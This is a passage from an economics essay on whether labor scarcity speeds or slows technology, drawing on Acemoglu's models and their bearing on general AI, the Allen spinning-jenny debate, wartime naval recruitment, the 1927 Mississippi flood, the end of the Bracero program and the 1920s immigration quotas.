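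Acemoglu makes the same point about Habakkuk's comparison of Britain and America. If markets were perfectly competitive, Britain would have lost by copying American machines, since British firms would otherwise have bought them already. The American technology would have suited American circumstances without being better. Under perfect competition, a small change in technology caused by labor scarcity adds nothing to net output, because firms have already chosen the best level. This is also a problem for Vance's argument that cheap labor is a crutch. If firms with cheap workers are choosing sensibly, and nobody else would gain from a different choice, taking the workers away makes the economy poorer.

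Scarcity can bring a real gain only if the economy is using too little technology to begin with. Acemoglu gives two reasons why it might be. The first is an externality. A firm that works out a new method creates knowledge that other firms can use, and because it earns nothing from their gains, it innovates too little. The second is that a monopolist supplies the technology. It bears the whole cost of an improvement but collects only part of the value, since its customers keep the rest, so it stops improving the technology too soon.

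The size of the gain depends on how much value the customers keep. In Acemoglu's model with a monopolist, if customers spend half their revenue on the supplier's machines, net output equals three times *G*, minus the cost of the technology. In the second example, going from 0.755 to 0.858 while keeping all the workers would then raise net output by 1.9 percent. The technology is the same as before, but here the monopolist had been holding it back.

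Even then, scarcity may not make the country richer, because fewer people are working and better technology may make up for only part of the lost output. In another of Acemoglu's examples, a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5 and technology from 0.75 to 0.80, but employment drops by almost half. He shows that output can rise in such a case if the effect on technology is strong enough.

### Rising wages and different industries

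Wages have risen for most of the past two centuries, which seems to conflict with the idea that better technology lowers what one more worker adds. Acemoglu answers this objection with a model in which more automation does lower what one more worker adds at any moment, but the experience of automating also adds to the knowledge that every firm uses in the following years. This raises wages by more and more over time.

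In that model, scarce labor leads to more automation, which permanently speeds up growth in output and wages. This result is the closest in this theory to Vance's claim, because cheap labor permanently slows growth. It depends heavily on Acemoglu's assumption that automating produces the useful knowledge. If firms learned more from designing tools for workers than from automating, scarce labor would slow growth by drawing effort away from those tools.

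He also extends the argument to an economy with many industries. When workers become scarce, wages rise everywhere, and each industry reacts according to its own technology, so scarce labor can speed invention in one industry while slowing it in another. An increase in robot patents would then show only part of the effect, and an economy-wide average might show no effect.

### How automation can limit itself

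In Zeira's example, automation encouraged more automation, because each machine raised wages and made the next one profitable. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, describe a feedback that works against automation. In their model, researchers choose between automating existing tasks and creating new tasks that people do better than machines, and each new task replaces an old one. Including new tasks is realistic, since Acemoglu and Restrepo cite evidence that new kinds of jobs account for a large share of US employment growth over the previous 35 years.

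The feedback works through the cost of labor. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) explain in a shorter research brief that automation raises productivity more than wages, so labor becomes cheaper relative to what it produces. Suppose a person does a task for $20 and a machine could do it for $18, which gives researchers a reason to develop the machine. If earlier automation brings the human cost down to $17, the machine no longer saves money. Meanwhile, a new service that people could provide and customers would pay $19 for becomes profitable. Researchers therefore move from automating old work to creating new work, which raises the demand for people again.

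Cheap labor therefore redirects research in this model, as Caplan argued, and the two kinds of invention can continue side by side. But this balance fails if the long-run cost of capital is low enough compared with wages, because automating is then always profitable and machines eventually do every task. According to the brief, there is no guarantee that the balancing force is strong enough.

Nakamura and Zeira add new tasks to Zeira's model without removing old ones, and they trace the connection in the opposite direction, from new tasks to automation. New tasks for people raise wages, and firms need high wages before adopting the next machine is profitable. For firms to adopt every new machine, people have to gain new tasks faster than machines take over old ones. Automation might therefore stall in a country that created no new work.

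David Hémous and Morten Olsen built a model in which economic growth determines when firms automate. Firms invent new products, which workers make by hand at first, and can later pay to automate them. While wages are low, automation isn't worth the cost, so most research goes into new products, and the economy still grows. As growth raises wages, automation becomes profitable and increases rapidly, and the wages of less skilled workers then lag behind those of skilled workers. Nakamura and Zeira note that machines in this model replace only unskilled workers, which was a reasonable simplification for factory robots but does not suit software that writes legal memos.

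A rough calculation shows how long cheap labor can delay automation. Suppose that automating a product becomes profitable once the wage reaches $16, and that the wage is now $8 and grows by 2 percent a year. The wage will reach $16 in 35 years. If immigration lowers the wage by 5 percent and growth then continues as before, automation arrives about two and a half years later. The delay is modest, and a longer one would require a much larger drop in wages or slower wage growth.

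### Which assumptions fit general AI

Acemoglu's model of a single supplier selling to many firms fits general AI much better than perfect competition does. The cost *C*(*t*) corresponds to the cost of training a model, and the cost of making each machine corresponds to the cost of running it. A few companies, rather than one, sell the leading models, but Acemoglu obtains the same results with several competing suppliers. So scarce labor could lead to improvements in AI that benefit the whole economy.

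His assumption that technology has one sign is harder to defend, because the same general AI model replaces workers in some jobs and assists them in others. The table below mixes the two worked examples to show how much this matters. A share *s* of the economy uses technology that multiplies what workers do (the *t* × √*L* example), and the rest uses technology that replaces them (the 2 × √(*L* + *t*) example). One supplier chooses a single *t* for both.

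| Share *s* where technology assists | *t* when *L* = 1 | *t* when *L* = 0.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.755 | 0.858 | +14% |
| 20% | 0.797 | 0.834 | +5% |
| 31% | 0.821 | 0.820 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.866 | 0.793 | −8% |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.707 | −29% |

With these formulas, losing half the workforce speeds up the technology if assistance makes up less than about 31 percent of its use, and slows it down otherwise. Other formulas would give a different threshold. But cheap labor could either speed up or slow down general AI, and near the threshold its net effect could be close to zero even though both forces are strong.

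Counting which uses of AI replace people and which assist them doesn't show whether AI is labor-saving, because that also depends on how much customers want. Suppose an assistant lets each customer-service agent handle twice as many calls. If the number of calls is fixed, the company needs half as many agents and one more agent adds nothing, so a tool that only assists people is strongly labor-saving. If cheaper service leads the company to offer far more of it, one more agent may be worth more than before, which would make the same tool strongly labor-complementary.

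Other assumptions in these models fit general AI poorly. Zeira gave the jobs of engineers and chief executives as examples of work that is very hard to automate, but language models became good at programming before robots became good at cleaning. Low pay for cleaners therefore does little to weaken the case for a technology that starts with programmers. Acemoglu measures the cost of technology in goods, so wages don't directly affect it. AI companies, however, pay people to write code and prepare training data, so cheaper labor could make their models cheaper to build. Acemoglu and Restrepo's feedback depends on new tasks in which people have an advantage for some time. A general model may learn a new task soon after people invent it, which would weaken the feedback, and cheap enough computing power could remove it altogether. Restrepo examined that case in a 2025 model of general AI.

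The theory can't settle whether labor scarcity speeds or slows investment in general AI, because the answer depends on the sign of *G*<sub>Lt</sub>, an empirical fact that can change. *G*<sub>Lt</sub> describes the effect of the next improvement, not of the technology people use today. An AI model that makes mistakes needs a person to check its work, so improving it may make that person more valuable. Once the model can finish the job alone, improving it further may make that person less valuable. Acemoglu suggests that the technologies of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries may have been strongly labor-saving while today's may not be. He calls this an open empirical question and describes the evidence he had in 2010 as suggestive but not conclusive. Economists have since tested it with patents, which can show what inventors worked on when labor costs changed, but most of those patents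 cover machines built for particular tasks.

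## 2009 to 2026: Whether high wages explain the Industrial Revolution

In a 2009 book, the economic historian Robert Allen argued that Britain pulled ahead of other countries in the eighteenth century because its labor was expensive. Habakkuk had similarly explained why American factories overtook British ones a century later. In eighteenth-century Britain, wages were high compared with the cost of capital, and coal was cheap. Machines that used a lot of equipment and fuel but few workers therefore saved money in Britain but would have lost money in France or India. Allen extended the argument to invention. Developing a machine costs money, so nobody in France had a reason to develop one that nobody there would have used.

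*The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen 2007) measures how expensive labor was by dividing the wage by the yearly cost of capital, which is the price of capital goods multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and 5 percent for wear. This ratio was about the same in England and France at the end of the Middle Ages. After 1600 it rose in England and fell in France, and by the eighteenth century the English ratio was up to 2.4 times the French one. The only Indian figure, for Pune in 1819, is lower still.

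### What a spinning jenny earned

Allen's main test is the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one woman spin many threads at once. James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, developed it in the mid-1760s. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies by 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state support, even though the French government had obtained a jenny in 1771 and promoted it. Britain imported only about 1.6 times as much raw cotton as France, so the size of the industry explains little of the gap. Because the jenny needed no coal, it tests only the wage part of Allen's argument.

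Allen asked what return a woman spinning at home would earn if she bought a 24-spindle jenny. He found the rate *r* that solves

*J* = the sum over ten years of (*w* × Δ*L* − *m*) / (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>

where *J* is the price of the jenny, *w* a spinner's daily wage, Δ*L* the days of labor saved in a year, *m* the yearly cost of maintenance and *t* the year. The days saved are

Δ*L* = *Y* × *D* × (1 − 1/*P*)

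where *Y* is the number of days worked in a year, *D* the share of a full day that she spins, and *P* how many times more she spins in an hour with the jenny.

In England a spinning jenny cost 840 pence and a spinner earned 6.25 pence a day. Allen assumed that she worked 250 days a year at 40 percent of full time, or 100 full days, and that the jenny tripled her output. On those assumptions it saved 67 days of work a year, worth 417 pence. After 84 pence for maintenance, the spinner gained 333 pence a year, a return of 38 percent. In France the jenny cost 2,800 sous and the wage was 9 sous a day. The 67 days were worth 600 sous, maintenance cost 280, and the return was 2.5 percent. Other investments paid about 15 percent, so the jenny was worth buying in England but not in France. For India Allen calculated a return of −5.2 percent, but he had to estimate the price of an Indian jenny and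 assume that women earned half of men's wages.

Some of the other inputs are also rough. Allen had prices only for larger workshop jennies, so he halved those prices, and he took the maintenance rate from a hand-spinning machine used in India in the 1950s. Across the nine combinations of *D* and *P* he tried, the return ranged from 12 to 59 percent in England and from −22 to 15 percent in France, so the ranking of the two countries is more reliable than the exact figures.

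Low wages made the jenny less profitable in France, but the high price of the machine mattered more. At the exchange rate Allen used, the English wage was 12.5 sous and the English jenny cost 1,680 sous. French spinners would have earned a return of about 15 percent with the English wage and the French price, and about 22 percent with the French wage and the English price.

### What the spinner did with her spare time

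Allen's calculation assumes that a woman who buys a jenny still makes 100 pounds of yarn a year, working 33 days instead of 100. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese pointed out in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution* (2011) that people bought jennies to earn more. If she keeps working 100 days and makes 300 pounds, the jenny is very profitable in both countries, and the French return exceeds 15 percent in eight of the nine combinations.

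Allen first replied, in *The Spinning Jenny* (2011), that spinners probably had a target level of consumption and worked only as much as they needed to reach it. That is hard to believe, given how poor most spinners were. His *Spinning their Wheels* (2018) accepted that constant working time was more realistic, but argued that the jenny was still profitable only in England once the other steps in making yarn were counted. By his estimates, a pound of cotton yarn took about 2.07 days of work, of which spinning was only one day. Most of the rest was carding, which means brushing the fibers straight. A jenny that triples spinning speed cuts the total to 1.4 days, so a woman who does every step herself makes only about 48 percent more yarn.

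The table compares the three versions, all with a jenny that triples spinning speed. The last row is a rough calculation from Allen's prices and labor requirements.

| After buying a jenny, the spinner... | Return in England | Return in France |
|---|---|---|
| makes the same yarn in fewer days | 38% | 2.5% |
| works the same days and only spins | 139% | 54% |
| works the same days and also cards, cleans and winds | about 22% | below zero |

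Allen's conclusion therefore holds if households had to do their own carding, but not if they could buy carded cotton at the going wage and specialize in spinning. Hardly any French households bought jennies. Low wages may have been the reason, but a shortage of carded cotton or of people who could build and repair jennies could also explain it.

### How much spinners earned

Women and children did most of the spinning, while much of the evidence for high British wages comes from men in the building trades. Humphries (2011) challenged the high-wage account in *The Lure of Aggregates and the Pitfalls of the Patriarchal Perspective*. Allen (2014) replied in *The high wage economy and the industrial revolution* with evidence that women and children had shared in the high wages.

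*Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (Humphries and Schneider, 2019) uses more than 2,500 records of spinners' earnings from the late sixteenth to the early nineteenth century. Allen had relied on writers of the period who claimed that a sturdy woman could spin a pound of yarn a day, which by his account earned her 8 pence. Most spinners in the records spun less than half a pound a day, barely earned enough to support themselves, and saw no sharp rise in pay in the mid-eighteenth century.

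Allen answered an early version of this work in his 2018 paper. He argued that many of the output records came from spinning schools and charity schemes, whose workers were there because they were inexperienced or unproductive, and that the other records rarely show how many hours a woman worked. He had always assumed that a typical spinner worked 40 percent of full time and earned about 3.2 pence a day, and the new figures match that after 1730, when the samples are large. He also cited an 1823 history that puts the cost of spinning a pound of cotton in 1760 at 9 pence, or about 1.1 days of work at a female servant's wage.

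*Losing the Thread*, by Humphries and Schneider, added 1,726 observations and returned to the same 1823 book. The book describes a weaver who used 12 pounds of yarn in 14 days and needed three helpers. If the helpers spent half their time spinning, each produced 0.57 pounds per full day of spinning. Thomas Jefferson made enslaved women spin cotton to measure their output, and his figures come to about half a pound for a full day. For cotton, half a pound a day looks closer to the truth than a pound.

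But low daily pay does not prove that spinning was cheap, because merchants paid by the pound. Humphries and Schneider had 2,187 observations of the price per pound, which is the unit labor cost. After allowing for the type of source, worker and fiber, they found no significant trend and no jump around 1760. This weakens Allen's argument more than the low earnings do, because it removes his explanation of when people mechanized. His series had once shown spinners' pay peaking at 12 pence a day in the early 1770s, but he later dropped that figure, and without it pay was flat from 1750 to 1779.

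None of this shows that spinning was as cheap in France. Humphries and Schneider note that the comparison would require records of what French spinners were paid.

The two sides also disagree about whether low pay could have encouraged mechanization. Humphries and Schneider quote Andrew Ure, who wrote in 1835 that the constant aim of better machinery was to replace men with women and children. Allen accepts this for the power loom, which let factory owners replace well-paid male weavers with low-paid women. He rejects it for the jenny because women ran both the spinning wheel and the jenny, so lower pay only reduced the savings from switching to the jenny. Allen's argument is stronger. A plentiful supply of cheap workers can speed up mechanization when a machine lets them do the work of expensive ones, but slows it when the machine replaces the cheap workers.

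### Builders' wages

Judy Stephenson challenged the wage data behind the high-wage account. By Allen's summary, she argued that the London wage series historians use record the rates contractors charged their clients, and that workers received as much as 30 percent less. Allen replied that his series for craftsmen matches what master craftsmen earned in her records, and that averaging in the lower-paid journeymen would reduce it by only 8 percent. For laborers the reduction would be 17 percent. He added that most builders worked on piece rates and so probably earned more than the daily rate.

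Even if Stephenson is right, the effect on Allen's comparison is limited, because builders' wages are also part of the cost of capital. Allen assumes that labor accounts for half the price of capital goods, so a 30 percent cut in the English wage lowers the ratio of wages to capital costs by only about 16 percent. England's ratio would fall from about 2.4 times France's to 2.0 times. The critique matters more for claims about living standards. It doesn't affect the jenny calculation, which uses spinners' pay.

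Allen also points to signs that English workers were better off. The share of wheat in English bread rose from 20 percent in 1688 to 62.5 percent in 1764, and Englishmen were taller than most other Europeans. But these facts also support critics who say that English workers were expensive because they were more productive.

### Productive workers and skilled mechanics

Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda argue that British workers produced more per day than French ones, so high wages didn't make British labor expensive per unit of output. This weakens Allen's general comparison, which uses wages per day, but has less effect on his calculation of the return on a jenny. If an English woman at the wheel produced 39 percent more yarn than a French one, just enough to cancel her higher wage, and a jenny's output was the same in both countries, the jenny would have saved her fewer days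 of work. Allen's English return would then fall from 38 to about 27 percent, still far above the French return because English jennies were cheaper.

Kelly and his co-authors think Britain's real advantage was its unusual number of skilled mechanics. Cheap jennies may be a sign of this, since a country with many good joiners and metalworkers can build machines more cheaply. If so, Allen's argument and theirs partly describe the same advantage.

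According to *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2022), they also compared 41 English counties and found that industry grew where wages were low and mechanical skills were plentiful. This is awkward for Allen, because if high wages drove mechanization, high-wage counties should have led. Instead, mechanized spinning took off in Lancashire, where Hargreaves worked, and Allen himself describes the district where Hargreaves was born as poor.

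Forty-one counties are a small sample, and low wages may have attracted factories for reasons unrelated to invention. Coal was also far cheaper near the northern coalfields than in London and the south, so cheap energy, the other half of Allen's argument, may explain why industry grew in some low-wage counties. A machine developed in response to Britain's overall wage level could still have spread fastest where factory workers were cheap. Low wages would also favor technology that is strongly labor-complementary in Acemoglu's sense, because cheap workers make each such machine more valuable.

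Allen responded to the skills argument in his 2007 paper by arguing that mechanical skill was itself a response to prices, since English artisans took an interest in machines because machines were profitable. Hargreaves could not read or write, had no contact with scientists and got his money from a small farmer and merchant, so he owed little to the upper-class scientific culture that Mokyr had stressed. The example is a good reply to Mokyr's earlier work but a weaker one to the claim about mechanics, because Hargreaves was the sort of practical tinkerer that Kelly and his co-authors have in mind.

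### When the navy took the men

Comparing whole countries can't settle this, because only one country industrialized first. Voth and his co-authors compared places within England and Wales during the wars against France from 1793 to 1815. At the peak, the army and navy had about 350,000 men, or 10 to 14 percent of the adult male workforce, and they recruited much more heavily in some places than others. Recruitment removed workers without making those who stayed more productive, so the objection about unit labor cost does not apply.

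Voth and colleagues traced recruits through army records and the crew lists of 262 warships. They traced machines through government surveys of farming and newspaper advertisements for farms on sale or to let, which often listed the equipment. They found 3,878 machines that replaced manual work, such as threshing machines and horse rakes, and 997 that made new work possible, such as turnip cutters for preparing animal feed. Threshing had taken up about half of all farm labor between November and March, and threshing machines raised output per worker about fivefold.

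Farm machines may displace workers who then enlist, so a correlation between recruitment and machine use could arise because machines increased recruitment. The three economists therefore used the depth of the sea as an instrumental variable for recruitment. Captains had to find their own crews, and often sent press gangs ashore in small boats to take men by force. The boats could not go far and the biggest warships needed water about 15 meters deep, so press gangs could more easily reach places near deep water. The economists studied 886 rural areas within 15 kilometers of the coast and compared those near deep water with those off shallow water, controlling for distance from the shore.

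Two neighboring parts of Norfolk, Smithdon and Clackclose, illustrate the method. Both had about 1,000 people and similar land, but Smithdon was 2.4 kilometers from deep water and Clackclose was 39 kilometers away. The navy recruited in Smithdon but not in Clackclose, and Smithdon ended up with 14 labor-saving machines, compared with 7 in Clackclose.

Across all the coastal areas, doubling naval recruitment led to roughly one extra labor-saving machine per area, compared with an average of 1.4. The effect on the other machines was close to zero and statistically insignificant. If deep water had simply made farmers richer or better informed, they would probably have bought more turnip cutters too. Other checks also support the result. Deep water did not predict army recruitment or the location of commercial ports, and made no difference in areas where the navy took nobody. In *Where have all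 the workers gone?*, Caprettini also reports that wages were higher where recruitment was heavier, and quotes a Yorkshire observer who put the wartime rise at 20 to 25 percent.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a simple comparison of all 2,603 areas, with the same kinds of controls, doubling recruitment is associated with only about 0.07 extra machines, less than a tenth of the estimate from the instrument. Voth and colleagues attribute most of the difference to patchy records, since they had crew lists for about a third of ships and could place only about a third of the sailors on those lists. Patchy records would bias the simple estimate toward zero, but a gap this large still calls for caution. In a new version of the paper, *Fighting for Growth*, Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2026) write that the evidence "suggests" that the link is causal.

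Skills made a large difference. The researchers counted young men who had trained before the wars as wheelwrights, watchmakers and similar craftsmen. In places with at least two, doubling recruitment went with about 0.28 extra labor-saving machines. In places with one or none, it went with about 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. These figures come from the simple comparison, so they may partly reflect other differences between the two groups of places. But they suggest that scarce labor led to machines only where somebody could build and repair them. Easy credit also helped, since farmers responded more strongly to shortages where there were local banks.

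This is good evidence that labor scarcity sped up adoption, at least on English farms with craftsmen nearby. The effect may differ elsewhere. Voth and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Franck that found labor shortages had ambiguous effects on the use of technology in nineteenth-century France.

### Did scarcity produce the inventions?

The war came too late to explain the Industrial Revolution's first inventions, since the jenny, Arkwright's water frame and the threshing machine already existed when it began. Caprettini acknowledges that progress started before 1800 and was fastest in textiles. He suggests that wars caused similar shortages throughout the eighteenth century, when Britain was at war about one year in three, but the three economists have not tested this.

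Allen infers from profitability that high wages caused invention. He estimates that the jenny cost no more than £500 to develop, which was worth risking only if people would buy the machine. Even in his account, high wages alone were not enough. The Dutch Republic had them too, but nobody invented the jenny there because it had no cotton industry. In Acemoglu's terms, the market-size effect mattered as well as the price effect.

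Low wages did not stop people from inventing labor-saving machines. The French state paid for an automatic loom and a steam tractor that were never worth using at French prices. Andrew Meikle, who invented the first successful threshing machine, was a Scot, and Adam Smith thought wages were lower in Scotland than in England. English farmers adopted the machine first in the north, where farm wages were higher. These cases are consistent with wages influencing who uses a machine more than who invents it.

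The timing is also a problem for the high-wage explanation. Allen finds that the profit from mechanizing spinning rose sharply in the late seventeenth century, but Hargreaves didn't build his jenny until some seventy years later. In the 1740s, John Wyatt and Lewis Paul reportedly spent £50,000 to £60,000 on a spinning machine and failed. High wages may explain why inventors kept trying, but not why they succeeded in the 1760s. Growing demand for cotton and better mechanical skills are at least as likely to explain that success.

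Labor scarcity may also have improved technology more slowly, through the process Paul David described, in which people get better at what they already use. From 1841 to 1872, makers entered threshing machines in competitions run by the Royal Agricultural Society of England. Machines from areas where the navy had recruited heavily decades earlier threshed more wheat per worker. Where past recruitment was twice as high, output per worker was higher by about 11 percent of the average in the simple comparison and 29 percent in the instrumental-variable estimate. The labor shortage had ended by then, but farmers had kept the machines and local craftsmen had kept working on them. The evidence covers 306 machines from only 67 makers, who may have settled in those areas for other reasons, and Voth and colleagues leave the result out of the 2026 abstract.

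## 2011 to 2022: What firms and farms did when workers suddenly arrived or left

Voth and his co-authors had to work from patchy records of the sailors the navy took. For the twentieth century, economists have better data on firms and farms, and several events that suddenly added or removed workers in some places but not others. They have mostly measured the adoption of machines, because the machines were usually already on sale.

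### Factories that received more workers

In the 1980s and 1990s, immigration raised the supply of less-educated workers much faster in some American cities than in others. *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (Lewis 2011) found that metalworking and equipment plants in the cities with faster growth adopted significantly less machinery per unit of output. These plants had initially planned to adopt about as much as plants elsewhere, so they were probably not just less inclined to use machinery to begin with.

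The data come from two government surveys, in 1988 and 1993, that each asked roughly 10,000 plants which of 17 technologies they used, such as robots and automated inspection. An earlier version of the work, *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique* (Lewis 2005), compares 143 cities by their ratio of workers who had not finished high school to workers who had. Many of the workers without a diploma were assemblers, welders and inspectors, whose work the new machines could do. Where the ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the average employee's plant used about 0.5 fewer technologies, on a base of 6. The gap was no smaller when Lewis compared plants within the same narrow industries. Some plants stopped using technologies they already had.

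Causation could run the other way if less-educated workers look for cities whose factories have few machines. Lewis therefore used an instrumental variable based on where immigrants from each part of the world lived in 1970. New immigrants tend to settle near people from home, so many Mexican immigrants were likely to move to Los Angeles, where about a third of Mexican immigrants lived in 1970, regardless of how many machines its factories used. Three-quarters of recent Mexican immigrants had not finished high school. With this method, the estimated effect of immigration on machinery was, if anything, larger.

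This evidence is weakened by the fact that a plant can change its products as well as its methods. A plant that switches from precision machine tools to simple metal fittings will need fewer robots, and a survey of robots can't be used to distinguish it from a plant that makes the same goods as before by hand. In a later review, *Immigration and Production Technology*, Lewis (2012) reports that shifts between industries typically absorbed less than 10 percent of the change in workers' skills that immigration caused, but industry categories are broad and can hide changes in products. Christian Dustmann and Albrecht Glitz used data on individual German firms and found that 71 percent of the adjustment took place inside firms that stayed in business. This makes a change of method more likely, though a single firm can also change its products.

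*Migrants and Firms* (Imbert, Seror and colleagues, 2022) followed Chinese manufacturing firms from 2000 to 2006, when large numbers of people were moving from the countryside to the cities. Because successful factories attract migrants, the study used only the migration that followed shocks to farm incomes. When more migrants arrived, manufacturing used more labor and productivity declined. Patent applications shifted toward labor-intensive technology, and firms adopted product varieties that needed more labor.

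The fall in productivity is some of the best evidence for Vance's view, but it is hard to interpret. Productivity can fall because new workers have less experience or because a firm now makes simpler goods, even if the technology available to it stays the same. Imbert and colleagues reported in an earlier working paper that firms innovated less in the longer run, but in the abstract of the published article they mention only the change in the kind of technology. Six years is also a short time to see whether firms that put off automation ever catch up.

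Cheap labor has not always discouraged factories from buying machinery. Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2019) studied immigration to US counties between 1860 and 1930, and found that until around 1890 factory capital complemented both skilled and unskilled labor, and unskilled labor more strongly. During that period, an owner who could hire more unskilled workers had more reason to buy equipment for them to use. Lewis's result therefore describes the automation equipment of the 1980s and 1990s, and a different kind of machine could produce the opposite result.

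### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross set up refugee camps, but white planters effectively ran many of them. The planters made Black refugees work and had those who tried to leave beaten and brought back. Many Black families then left for Chicago and other northern cities.

Hornbeck and Naidu (2014), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used the flood to study what planters did without these workers. They compared 163 cotton-growing counties in four states by how much of each had flooded, controlling for differences that existed before 1927. By 1930, the Black share of the population in flooded counties had fallen by 14 percent relative to other counties, and it stayed lower for decades. By 1940, farm equipment in flooded counties was worth 46 to 81 percent more than it would otherwise have been,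 depending on the controls used.

The total population barely changed because white people moved in, but planters lost Black workers whose wages discrimination had kept low. Southern states had made it illegal to hire another planter's workers, and the threat of violence discouraged Black workers from leaving. Without these workers, planters probably had to pay more for labor, though there are no county wage data to confirm it.

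Planters were slow to buy tractors even when labor became scarce. Replacing mules and horses with tractors to plant and cultivate cotton cut the labor needed by about 30 percent, but workers still had to pick the cotton by hand until the mechanical picker spread in the middle of the century. Planters needed so many people at harvest that they hired them for the whole year, so a tractor that saved work in spring saved little money. This may be why flooded counties had only about 0.04 more tractors per farm in 1940. When a machine does only part of a job, the hours an employer can stop paying for (*h* in the adoption arithmetic) may be far fewer than the hours of work the machine replaces.

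The main weakness of the comparison is that the flood destroyed equipment as well as driving workers away, and planters may have replaced old equipment with better models. If that explained the results, the value of equipment should have jumped soon after the flood, and other counties should have caught up as their own equipment wore out. Instead, Hornbeck and Naidu found that by 1930 flooded counties had only recovered, and that they pulled ahead afterward. Counties near other large southern rivers, which had looked similar before 1927 but did not flood that year, showed no such change relative to counties farther away. The widening gap after 1940 is less reliable evidence, because so much else was changing in the South.

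Landowners do not seem to have gained from using more machines. They tried hard to keep their workers, and land prices did not jump after the flood, as they would have if buyers had expected mechanization to make farms more profitable. Yet by 1940 the value of crops per resident was about 45 percent higher than it would have been without the flood. So expensive labor can raise output per person without making employers better off, because they are also paying for more equipment and land. The rise in productivity doesn't show that cheap labor had been holding planters back, since they knew their costs and preferred to farm as they had before. The families who left may well have gained, but land prices don't measure that.

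### The end of the Bracero program

From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico let American employers hire Mexican workers, called braceros, on temporary contracts. After the Second World War almost all braceros worked on farms, nearly half a million a year at the program's peak. The government ended the program on 31 December 1964 to raise American farm workers' wages and create jobs for them. The secretary of labor soon claimed that ending it had created tens of thousands of jobs, because employment had risen in three states that had used braceros, but he did not check whether employment had also risen in states that hadn't.

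Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, made that comparison. They searched government archives for the number of braceros in each state and measured a state's exposure by the share of its seasonal farm workers who were Mexican in 1955. The share was above 20 percent in Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas. Other states had fewer braceros or none.

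The three economists first worked out what should happen to wages. If farms carry on with the same land, equipment and methods, the wage rises by roughly

*b* × [*s*<sub>K</sub> × *s*<sub>L</sub>/(*s*<sub>L</sub> + *s*<sub>T</sub>) × 1/*μ* + *s*<sub>T</sub>/(*s*<sub>L</sub> + *s*<sub>T</sub>) × 1/*σ*]

Here *b* is the share of workers the policy excludes, and *s*<sub>K</sub>, *s*<sub>L</sub> and *s*<sub>T</sub> are the shares of farm income that go to capital, to labor, and to land and materials combined. The elasticity *μ* measures how easily capital can replace labor and land together, and *σ* how easily land can replace labor. Clemens and colleagues set the three shares at 0.54, 0.39 and 0.07, and both elasticities at 1.6. The first term in the brackets is about 0.29 and the second about 0.10, so they add up to roughly 0.4. In a heavily exposed state, where *b* is 0.3, wages should rise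 by about 12 percent.

The first term reflects the extra equipment per remaining worker. If farms can cut back on equipment to match their smaller workforce, that term disappears and the predicted rise falls to about 3 percent. The second term reflects the extra land per worker, and it also disappears if farms can switch to a method that needs fewer workers per acre.

As a simplified example, suppose that picking tomatoes by hand takes 12 workers per 100 acres and picking them by machine takes 4. With 1,000 acres and 100 workers, farms can pick 750 acres by hand and 250 by machine. If 30 workers leave, farms can pick 375 acres by hand and 625 by machine, and the remaining 70 workers all have jobs. The wage doesn't change as long as some farms use each method, because if it rose above the break-even wage, more farms would switch to machines and need fewer workers.

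Wages matched this last prediction. Farm wages moved similarly in heavily and lightly exposed states, and in both groups they rose more slowly after 1964 than in states that had never had braceros. The estimated effect of exclusion was slightly negative, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and precise enough to reject both the 12 percent and the 3 percent predictions. American workers did not take more seasonal farm jobs either.

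Most of the evidence suggests that farmers did not replace the braceros with Mexican workers who had no permits, which would have meant there was no real shortage. More than 99.5 percent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning to Mexico, and arrests at the border did not rise much in the next few years. However, the counts of all hired farm workers, which would include those without permits, leave out 11 of the 46 states. There is also evidence against the idea that growers let the program end because they already had machines to replace the workers. In Congress, support for the program collapsed only among members from states that did not depend on it.

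### Where there was a machine and where there wasn't

The California tomato harvest is an unusually clear case of cheap labor slowing the adoption of a machine. A harvester that roughly doubled how much each worker could pick had been on sale since the late 1950s, but for several years few growers bought it. California's growers adopted it rapidly as soon as the braceros were gone, while growers in Ohio, where the end of the program had no effect, made no such shift. Cheap labor had delayed adoption by several years at most, since the machine was less than a decade old in 1964. The comparison covers one crop in two states, and the machine was too rough for the delicate tomatoes that growers sold fresh. But Clemens and colleagues found similar, though only suggestive, evidence for cotton picking and for preparing sugar beet fields.

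Growers of most other crops that relied on braceros, including lettuce, strawberries, asparagus and melons, had no comparable machine to buy. The table shows how output of nine major crops changed in states that had relied on braceros, relative to other states.

| Crop | Machine available in 1964? | Relative output after 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes, cotton | Yes | Small, short-lived fall |
| Sugar beets | For part of the work | Larger and longer fall |
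| Six other crops | No comparable machine | Large, lasting fall in five of the six |

These are comparisons between states, so some of the lost output may have moved to places that had never used braceros. Growers could also plant something else on the land or leave it fallow. The shortage did not quickly lead to a lettuce harvester. In Clemens and colleagues' model, wages in crops like lettuce can rise only until it pays to use the land for something else, which helps explain why wages did not rise much even where growers could not mechanize.

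The 1920s border closure shows a similar split between industries. Before the First World War, nearly a million European immigrants arrived each year. Laws passed in 1921 and 1924 eventually limited arrivals from the affected countries to 150,000 a year. The quotas were much tighter for southern and eastern Europe, so a town with many Italians lost far more newcomers than a town with as many Germans. *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets* (Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues, 2023) used this difference to compare 460 local labor markets before and after the change.

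Farmers who lost immigrant workers invested in more equipment and moved away from crops that needed a lot of labor. In mining, where 41 percent of workers were immigrants in 1900, little equipment could do their jobs until the 1940s. Mines in the affected areas reduced both their workforce and their capital because, as with the lettuce growers, losing workers left them with less use for their equipment.

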